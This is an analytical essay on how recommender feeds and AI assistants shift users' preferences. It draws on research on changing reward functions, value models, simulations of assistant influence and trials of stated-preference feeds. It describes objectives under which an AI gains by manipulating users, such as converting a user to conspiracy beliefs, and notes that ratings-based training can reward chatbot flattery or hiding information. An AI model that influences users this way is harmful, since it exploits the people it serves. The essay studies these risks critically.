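Most of the safeguards discussed so far would not help Tom. Nina can agree to ranking, read an explanation of it or change her settings, but Tom can't do any of these for her, and he may not use the app. A feed could therefore meet every condition for legitimately changing Nina's preferences and still harm him.

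Tom might adapt too. After a few months without dinners, he might start watching videos and decide that Thursdays had become a bit of a chore. The platform would then have two satisfied users, although each might gladly have gone out if the other had called. Edelman and colleagues warn that systems based on preferences can miss a decline in how much someone values social connection, because the decline looks like a preference for scrolling.

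*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI companions, which could undermine human relationships if users "retreat from the real". An AI companion for Nina might affect Tom more than videos do, because it could replace her conversations with him as well as their evenings out. But its designers could also make it encourage her to call him.

Researchers could measure these effects by varying how many of her friends' posts Nina saw, but only if they also asked Tom how often he heard from her and whether he wanted to hear from her more. If Tom reported a loss but Nina didn't, a survey of the platform's users might miss the harm.

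## What a system should aim for when its users' preferences change

An engineer who wanted Nina's feed to be good for her would have to specify an alignment target, the standard for judging the feed's choices. Nina preferred dinners with friends at the start of the year and videos by the end, and the feed caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight targets for cases like this and found a serious problem with every one.

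### A model in which the user can change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues let the user's state of mind, *θ*, change as well. *θ* includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since all of these affect how someone would rate the system's actions. If the system takes action *a* when the world is in state *s* and the user is in state of mind *θ*, the probability of reaching a new state *s*′ and a new state of mind *θ*′ is *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*). Each state of mind has its own reward function, so a user can rate the same action highly today and poorly next year.

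In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Being shown one turns him into a believer, who scores being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing him the theories, his original preferences return. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, while the believer would want it always to. The paper calls a case "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

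A policy counts as influencing someone if it changes how their state of mind is likely to develop, compared with doing nothing. A target creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best meets it influences the person.

### Eight targets

| Target | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Often favours changing people so that later steps score higher |
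| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Favours any change that people approve of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Can trap people in early preferences, or make them miserable pursuing them |
| Natural-shift reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than that development, and can still cause unwanted influence |
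| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not change how it develops | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Still favours influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One judgment that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgment the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

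Recommenders that learn from clicks over many sessions come closest to real-time reward. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 under this objective, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where only one change is possible and it can't be reversed. A system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person gives even slightly higher scores per step, on average, than the original person ever could.

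Final reward is even more permissive, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. A single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. The paper compares this target to training chatbots on people's ratings after reading a reply, which can reward flattery or hiding information.

Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences seems safer. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Asking about his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will ask to stay a believer.

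The same target can also push someone away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. An assistant optimizing initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. One optimizing natural-shift reward would do the same, because Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant.

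A system that optimizes only for immediate enjoyment would show someone clickbait even if it made them trust the service less later. YouTube explored optimizing for longer-term outcomes partly to avoid this.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. For example, a therapy chatbot may change someone as long as none of their possible selves would rather have had no chatbot.

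The paper rates how acceptably each target behaves in five examples. Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward never clearly misbehave, but constrained real-time reward does this by choosing inaction every time. In one example, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to get off the couch and exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but would be glad of it once she had more energy. Under both ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward, the trainer doesn't nudge her.

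Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only these numbers must treat both cases the same way. A designer would have to add other information to the formula, such as whether the influence works by misleading people.

### Three verdicts on the ten-session example

The user in the ten-session example at first values a session of friends' posts at 0.6 and a session of videos at 0.5. Five sessions of videos change these values to 0.2 and 0.9. In the table, *R*(*θ*, *a*) is the value of action *a* to someone in state of mind *θ*, and the subscripts 0, *t* and *h* stand for the start, the current session and the end.

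| Target | Total to maximise | Always friends' posts | Always videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*θ*₀, *a*ₜ) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(*θ*ₕ, *a*ₜ) | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Real-time reward favours videos because it measures how much the user enjoys each session at the time. It leaves out what the user thinks of the change in their tastes. Of the 7.0 points for videos, 4.5 come from the last five sessions, when the user values videos at 0.9 only because the feed has changed those tastes.

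Initial reward favours friends' posts, but it doesn't account for how much more the user would come to enjoy the videos. Like the earlier penalty on preference shifts, it would also exclude the local choir's posts.

Final reward gives videos their biggest lead, partly because it applies the user's final preferences to earlier sessions. It values the first five sessions of videos at 0.9 each, although the user valued them at only 0.5 while watching. It also scores each path by the preferences the user ends up with on that path, and in both cases those preferences favor the path taken. After watching videos, the user would give videos 9.0 and friends' posts 2.0. After seeing friends' posts, the user would give friends' posts 6.0 and videos 5.0.

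A defender of real-time reward might say that if the scores are right, videos really are better, just as converting Bob is better if he enjoys being a believer that much. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes two different selves use the same scale. If the original Bob knew how the system would use his score, he could protect himself by answering −1,000 instead of −100. The believer could then raise his own score to 2,000, and so on without end.

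Another option is to aim for what people truly want, regardless of what they say at a given moment. To learn this, an engineer would need either a perfect account of how people's answers differ from their true wants, or a way to make people calm, impartial and fully informed before asking them. The paper argues that neither is achievable in practice. It is still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

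### Recording why people value things

Edelman and colleagues think the problem begins with describing people by their preferences, because preferences leave out people's reasons. Written principles such as "be helpful" can include reasons, but different systems may interpret them differently. They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value and record how values support one another.

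One way to build such a model is to ask people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. In a study led by Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's authors, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some started with positions such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible, but after reflection said they would look for chances for her to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

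A feed's designer could ask Nina what she valued about a good Thursday. If she said it was being able to talk honestly about a bad week, the feed could look for chances for her to do that, instead of counting her comments as "connection". A year later, the designer could ask whether her new preference corrected a mistake or an omission in the old one. She might say that large dinners had always drained her and that she had gone only to please the others. If she could say only that she no longer thought about her friends, the designer would have much less reason to treat the change as progress.

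This is a better test than contentment, but the interviewer may suggest the reasons people give. Edelman and colleagues say that how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation is still an open question, and that their approach is mostly theoretical so far. The 89% figure shows that people found the interviews fair, but not that a feed built on them would improve anyone's friendships.

The company running a feed might ignore even a good description of Nina's values if it earned more by doing so. The paper therefore also suggests intermediaries that would negotiate for thousands of users and pay suppliers according to how much they had helped those users, judged by the users' own values. Someone would still have to measure that help, which is difficult when the benefit is a friendship that lasts 20 years.

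### Limits on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* keeps preferences in the model but limits what a system may do to them. The system estimates a person's well-being over the whole period and tries to increase it, subject to five constraints. The model also tracks the person's beliefs. It separates the actions an algorithm chooses from the way designers present them, so an auditor could tell whether a change came from the ranking or the app's layout.

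First, a system should not set someone's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values. Second, people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. Third, the system should limit how far and how fast it shifts their preferences relative to a baseline. Fourth, it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs their preferences depend on. Finally, when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

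The fourth constraint would be especially useful for friendships. If Ana's feed hides Ben's posts and she wrongly concludes that he has lost interest in her, the system could correct the error by showing her that he has posted six times this month.

The first two constraints are easier to get around. A feed could remove the conflict between Nina's viewing and her values by weakening her attachment to her friends. The test of looking back uses her final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward. The system therefore has to rely mainly on the limit on influence.

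As written, that limit has two flaws. One of its formulas restricts the gap from the baseline at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict the speed of change. If the limit is 0.5, a sudden shift of 0.4 passes and a gradual shift of 0.6 over ten years eventually fails. To limit speed, they would have to compare the gap at each step with the previous one. The formula also compares average preferences. If a feed had an even chance of moving someone far to the left or far to the right, the two possible shifts could cancel out in the average, and the feed would appear to have had no influence.

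These flaws should be fairly easy to fix. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch and leave the size of each limit, the baseline and the way to measure preferences for later work. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path is harmful, as with addiction.

### Whether serving present preferences freezes people

A system that serves people's current preferences could keep them from developing new ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind studied this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using a model of a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant.

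The main simulations have 1,000 people, each with a list of 60 numbers representing their values, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about a local community. Another list, which changes over time, represents the values that would best suit current conditions. At each step, people's values move a little at random, a little towards their neighbours' values and a little towards the values that suit conditions. Their assistants also pull them towards an estimate of their values. The estimate is always somewhat out of date because it is based on the past.

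For one person in steadily changing conditions, ignoring neighbours and random movement, the model gives a simple formula for how many steps the person's values lag behind:

lag = (1 + *α*/*λ*) / *w*

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. With the default settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so the lag is 2/0.05 = 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If *α* rises to 0.5, the lag is 120 steps, but if *α* stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag is 24 steps.

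People may not notice the lag, because in this model they judge the assistant by how well it matches them, not by how well either of them fits current conditions. With the default settings and steady change, the mismatch between person and assistant is so small that people would use the assistant about 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The researchers also simulated a sudden, large change in conditions. People with a weak assistant adapted quickly, while those with a strong one stayed badly adapted. The researchers call this second group "trapped", which may be too strong, because the simulation lasted only 150 steps and the paper's equations imply that people eventually catch up if conditions stop changing.

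In another version, institutions respond to what people value, so a lag in people's values also slows institutions down. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, conditions under the default settings change at a third of the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Without assistants, the fraction is one half. According to the paper, strong social influence can also erase differences between communities. In the equations for that result, the assistants' pull has disappeared by the time the population settles, so the result is not evidence that assistants cause the loss.

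The proposed remedy is to weaken an assistant's influence on someone who is poorly adapted, while also making it update its model of them faster. If only the influence is weakened, the assistant keeps an outdated model and later steers the person back toward their old preferences.

The central result follows almost directly from the assumptions. An assistant that pulls people towards their past preferences will slow changes in what they want, whereas one that orders the groceries they ask for, without trying to persuade them, need not. The model is more useful for showing that fast updating can largely offset the pull. The paper calls *α* "alignment strength" but notes that this is not the term's usual meaning, since *α* measures influence.

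The model also assumes that whatever direction society moves in is the right one. If everyone began to prefer watching videos to having dinner with friends, a man who still wanted to see his friends would be badly adapted by the model's standard, and the remedy would loosen his attachment to them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell good change from harmful change, and that holding on to older values may sometimes protect people.

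### Preferences about preferences

A designer could instead ask users which changes in themselves they would welcome. These meta-preferences closely resemble second-order desires. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one state of mind to another.

In the ten-session example, suppose the user says beforehand that coming to prefer videos to friends would be a loss of 1.5 points. The real-time total for videos falls from 7.0 to 5.5, below the 6.0 for friends' posts. If the system showed choir posts instead of videos, and the user said they would love to become someone who sings, the change would add to the total, and choir posts would score higher than friends' posts. Each of the three verdicts in the table would be the same in both cases, because the enjoyment is the same.

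This is a big advantage, but five sessions of videos could also change the user's answer. Asking beforehand keeps the system from influencing the answer, but it lets the user's earlier answer block later changes. Asking beforehand is still less restrictive than initial reward because people can approve changes in advance, though not ones they have never imagined. A designer could let the earlier answer expire after a few months and ask the user again after a break from the feed.

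Asking users about themselves also influences them. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who doesn't realise she wants to be a painter until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. That question may have helped her, but a platform that asked users every week whether they were lonely might harm some of them.

Edelman and colleagues object that using people's preferences about their preferences still requires outside judgment, because someone has to decide which of those preferences to trust. They are right, but users could make more of these decisions themselves than they do now, for example through the controllable feeds that Brown favours.

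*Constructive Alignment* credits the idea of meta-preferences to Franklin and colleagues but uses the term differently, for five constraints that the designer chooses. Someone who moves abroad hoping to become a different person may want their preferences to change much faster than the designer's limit allows.

Franklin and colleagues report that commercial recommenders have largely stopped using people's ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. That is a poor reason to ignore what people say if the aim is to help them have the preferences they would like to have.

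### Who decides what doing nothing means

Several of these proposals compare a system with inaction, but a feed has to show something, so the comparison needs a default feed. In the ten-session example, ParetoUD permits only the default, whatever it is. If the default is friends' posts, any video lowers the total as measured by the user's initial preferences. If the default is videos, any session of friends' posts lowers the total as measured by the preferences that videos produce. If the default is five sessions of each, ParetoUD permits only five of each.

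Carroll and colleagues reply that the idea of inaction is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is hard to define. In their clickbait example, they use ordinary news as the baseline, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran think the baseline should depend on the setting. For example, a designer might compare an educational system with a human tutor.

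A company should probably not choose its own baseline, because it could pick last year's feed and count all of that feed's influence as natural. An outside auditor could compare a new system with several baselines, such as friends' posts in chronological order, a feed the user has set up, and a month without the app. If the system looked harmful against all three, the choice of baseline would hardly matter. If the results disagreed, the auditor would at least know that the verdict depended on the baseline.

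A system also cannot avoid influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will affect people's preferences, even if no one intends this or the model leaves it out. Kanwal and Tran go further and say influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. But some systems influence people far more than others, and a designer can avoid rewarding a system for changing its users even if it will change them somewhat. *Constructive Alignment* sensibly proposes stricter requirements for systems that have more influence. A yearly birthday reminder would need much less scrutiny than a feed that someone reads for an hour a day.

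### Counting the friend

All eight targets depend on only one person's preferences. In the ten-session example, suppose Ben, one of the user's friends, gains 0.2 whenever the user spends a session on friends' posts, because the user often replies to him. Over ten sessions he gains 2.0. With his gain included, friends' posts score 8.0 and videos 7.0 by real-time reward, so even a small benefit to Ben can change which option scores higher. By final reward, videos still score higher, 9.0 to 8.0.

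Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to groups by having the reward function represent a group's combined preferences. Kanwal and Tran say that designers have to consider people's preferences jointly when those preferences affect each other. Neither paper works out how to do this. The population model includes other people only as an influence on someone's values, so it can't represent the loss of a friend.

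Adding up benefits could also lead an app to assign people friends according to need, which most people would not want. If Ben is lonely enough, filling the user's feed with his posts could produce the largest total benefit, even if the user finds him exhausting and has good reason to see less of him.

Edelman and colleagues describe other ways to make decisions together that may work better here. People sometimes ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, or look for rules they could justify to each other. Nina and her three friends, for example, might all agree to keep the dinners going. A feed that served each of them separately would not reflect this agreement. The feed could instead let them set up a shared Thursday reminder that any of them could leave.

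People outside the arrangement could still object if it crowded out their posts, and friends may disagree about how much they want to see of each other. But Ana and Ben could probably both accept a rule that the feed won't hide a friend's news just because a stranger's video would keep them watching longer. The platform could follow this rule without measuring Ben's loneliness, and Ana could still mute him.

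## Trials of feeds that follow what users say they want

The simplest way to find out what users want is to ask them. Platforms do this a little, through surveys and "show less" buttons, but they collect far fewer answers than clicks. Researchers have compared feeds based on users' answers with feeds based on their clicks, and have let a few people write the instructions for their own feeds.

### Three ways to choose tweets

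In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

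The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
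| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. But participants wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the political tweets it selected less. So what people say they want differs from what they click on, most clearly in politics.

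The researchers then used the answers to simulate a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. If someone said yes to eight tweets and was indifferent to six, the feed would contain all eight and two of the six.

This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A woman whose brother votes differently might see fewer of his tweets in such a feed.

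In earlier research on Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately, not just on impulse, in which case asking them to reflect will not remove the preference.

In a variant of the feed, the researchers broke ties between tweets by favouring those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the side effect of showing people more from their own side. It seems a fair compromise, because the designer's standard applies only where the user has no preference.

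Nobody used the third feed, so its effect on people over weeks or months is unknown. It was also drawn from a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by engagement ranking. A platform could choose from thousands, including more civil posts from the other side.

### Why replies can mislead a feed

Part of the gap between what users click on and what they say they want may arise because people sometimes engage with posts they dislike. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. They then calculated the correlation between the order of importance of each person's values and that of the values in the posts, where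 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

The values expressed in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own values (0.30 on average). The values that X's algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). This negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

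People's own likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). This is probably because people often reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a few arguments could bring someone many more posts they object to.

The evidence on replies is limited. The analysis covers 961 engagements by 149 people, and if 6.8% of these were replies, as in the study overall, there were only about 65. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test.

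Giving replies less weight can also push friends' posts down the feed, so a platform would do better to distinguish conversations between friends from arguments between strangers.

### The cost of steering a feed by resisting it

Users who know that a feed infers what they want from their clicks can try to correct it by changing what they click on. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models mathematically when this is worth the effort. In the model, users decide rationally whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises viewing time and infers each user's type from what they open.

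For example, suppose Ana's feed can show her videos, which keep her for 20 minutes, or friends' posts, which keep her for five. She values the videos at 0.5 and the friends' posts at 0.6. If she always opens the videos, the algorithm gains no viewing time by showing her anything else. Friends' posts bring more viewing time only if she opens fewer than a quarter (5/20) of the videos.

Other users' preferences can make this harder. If most people prefer videos, the algorithm will show Ana videos by default, and opening them only occasionally will not distinguish her from those users. She then has to refuse videos, though in the model one refusal is enough because people who prefer videos never refuse them.

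Whether she does so depends on her foresight. Shirali measures this as 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is her discount factor for each step, so a *γ* of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps. Refusing is worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than

*r*(friends) / (*r*(friends) − *r*(videos)) = 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.5) = 6

Here *r* is the value she gets from each kind of item. Refusing a video loses her 0.5 now and gains her 0.1 at each later step, so she makes up the loss after six steps. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she watches the videos and the feed keeps showing them. The number of steps she must look ahead grows quickly as the two values get closer. If she valued videos at 0.59, it would be 60.

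A "not interested" button lets Ana show what she wants without giving up videos entirely. Suppose that pressing it takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.025. She can still open about a quarter of the videos, for an average value of 0.125, so her first step is worth 0.1 instead of nothing. The horizon she needs then falls from six steps to five.

Shirali says such a signal shortens the horizon substantially, but it does so least when the temptation is strongest. The button would reduce the horizon to about two steps if videos kept Ana for six minutes, but only to 5.8 if they kept her for an hour.

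The model assumes that Ana knows what she values, that her tastes stay the same and that the algorithm is already based on an accurate account of how users behave. It also leaves out possible harm to her relationships. A like or reply is a signal to the person who posted as well as to the platform. If Ana stops answering Ben's posts about football because she wants to see less of it, Ben may think she has lost interest in him.

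### The controls that platforms offer

Large platforms offer buttons and settings of this kind. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes a review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the school, who identified nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. These controls vary widely between platforms and are quite limited, and little is known about how much they change a feed.

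Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of topics based on their activity and adjusts its recommendations when they edit the list (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram began testing the feature on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and announced it for the main feed in June. Threads, another Meta app, introduced tools called "Dear Algo" and "Your Algo" the same year (Ammon News, *Social media's next evolution*). A list of topics may help someone see more about cooking, but it is a poor way to ask for more posts from a particular person, such as a sister.

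Public figures on how many people use these controls are hard to find. The closest figure is from the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which 24% of participants were already using X's chronological feed. Choosing that feed requires only a simple switch, so the share of people who edit a list of topics could well be much lower.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that Minnesota has passed a law that would require platforms to offer feed controls and limit ranking that ignores them. University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* calls for platforms to test controls with young people and show that they work. This is sensible because few people will bother with a control that does not seem to work, and a control that does nothing may convince people that their feed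 reflects their wishes when it does not.

### Feeds built from a written request

People can say what they want to see more precisely in their own words than with a list of topics. *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, but nothing distressing or political. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Princeton for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers create feeds.

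A language model turns the request into a list of sources, such as accounts and hashtags, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both. The system then collects up to 100 recent posts from each source, and the model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions. The system leaves out posts that score 0.

The system ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses which matters most. It measures popularity as likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies, so a post with 40 likes, five reposts and ten replies scores 75. It combines the three rankings by giving each post points for its place in each one and weighting those points by the user's priorities.

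For example, suppose three posts are ranked by relevance, recency and popularity, and a post gets two points for first place in a ranking, one for second and none for third. A friend's post is first for relevance, second for recency and last for popularity. If the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, it scores 1.5. A viral post is last for relevance but first for recency and popularity, so it scores 0.8. If the user swaps the weights on relevance and popularity, the friend's post drops to 0.5 and the viral post rises to 1.8.

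Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, 20 of which covered more than one topic. In 15 feeds, they asked to see less of something, such as American news or posts designed to provoke outrage. Other people checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions, and judged that 70% were relevant and that Bonsai should have excluded 7%.

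Several participants were relieved to separate their wishes from their behaviour. One was glad to like and reply to posts without worrying about how this would change the feed. Shirali's model describes much the same burden. Others no longer felt that following a colleague out of politeness would fill their feed with that colleague's posts.

But the work put some people off. Four participants put a lot of effort into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after minimal changes. The other six were disappointed by their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also "to continue to be lazy". The participants were volunteers on a platform that attracts people interested in custom feeds, so most users would probably make less effort.

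### Few requests for friends

Only six of the 36 feeds included anything about the user's existing network. In the example El Malki and colleagues give, a participant asked for new accounts that people they already followed were following, which is closer to asking for friend suggestions than to asking for more of one's friends. Bonsai could not do this, and the participant found the resulting feed overwhelming because every post came from a stranger.

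Another participant tried to recreate the ordinary feed of accounts they followed. They noticed that they engaged most with posts from people they already followed, and went back to the ordinary feed. Their behaviour revealed something their written request had missed.

The Bonsai trial does not show that people don't want to see their friends. Participants could already see posts from people they followed in Bluesky's standard feed, and many of them used the site for work. Bonsai's form also asks what posts should be "about", which invites people to name topics, and what people say they want depends partly on how they are asked. In the surveys presented at Meta's antitrust trial, by contrast, users said they wanted more content from friends.

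### Whether stated wishes last

None of these studies compared people's answers to the same questions several months apart, so it is unclear whether stated wishes are more stable than clicks. Some Bonsai participants had trouble stating their wishes at all. One could recognise a good feed but not describe one. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it.

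Past feeds have probably shaped some of the answers too. Instagram's list of topics starts from what a person has already watched. After a year of videos, Nina might find her favourite kinds listed and sincerely approve them all. Her feed would then follow her stated wishes, but it would also preserve the change it had caused in her tastes. Asking her again after a break from the app would at least show whether her answer depended on her recent feed. The chronological feed in the Twitter study also reflects this influence, because ranking affects which accounts people follow, as Milli and colleagues point out.

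None of these studies measured contact with friends. A user could ask for more of a friend's posts, get them, and still never write to that friend. A trial could test whether such requests help people keep in touch by asking users to name the friends they want to stay in contact with, then promoting posts from a random selection of those friends.
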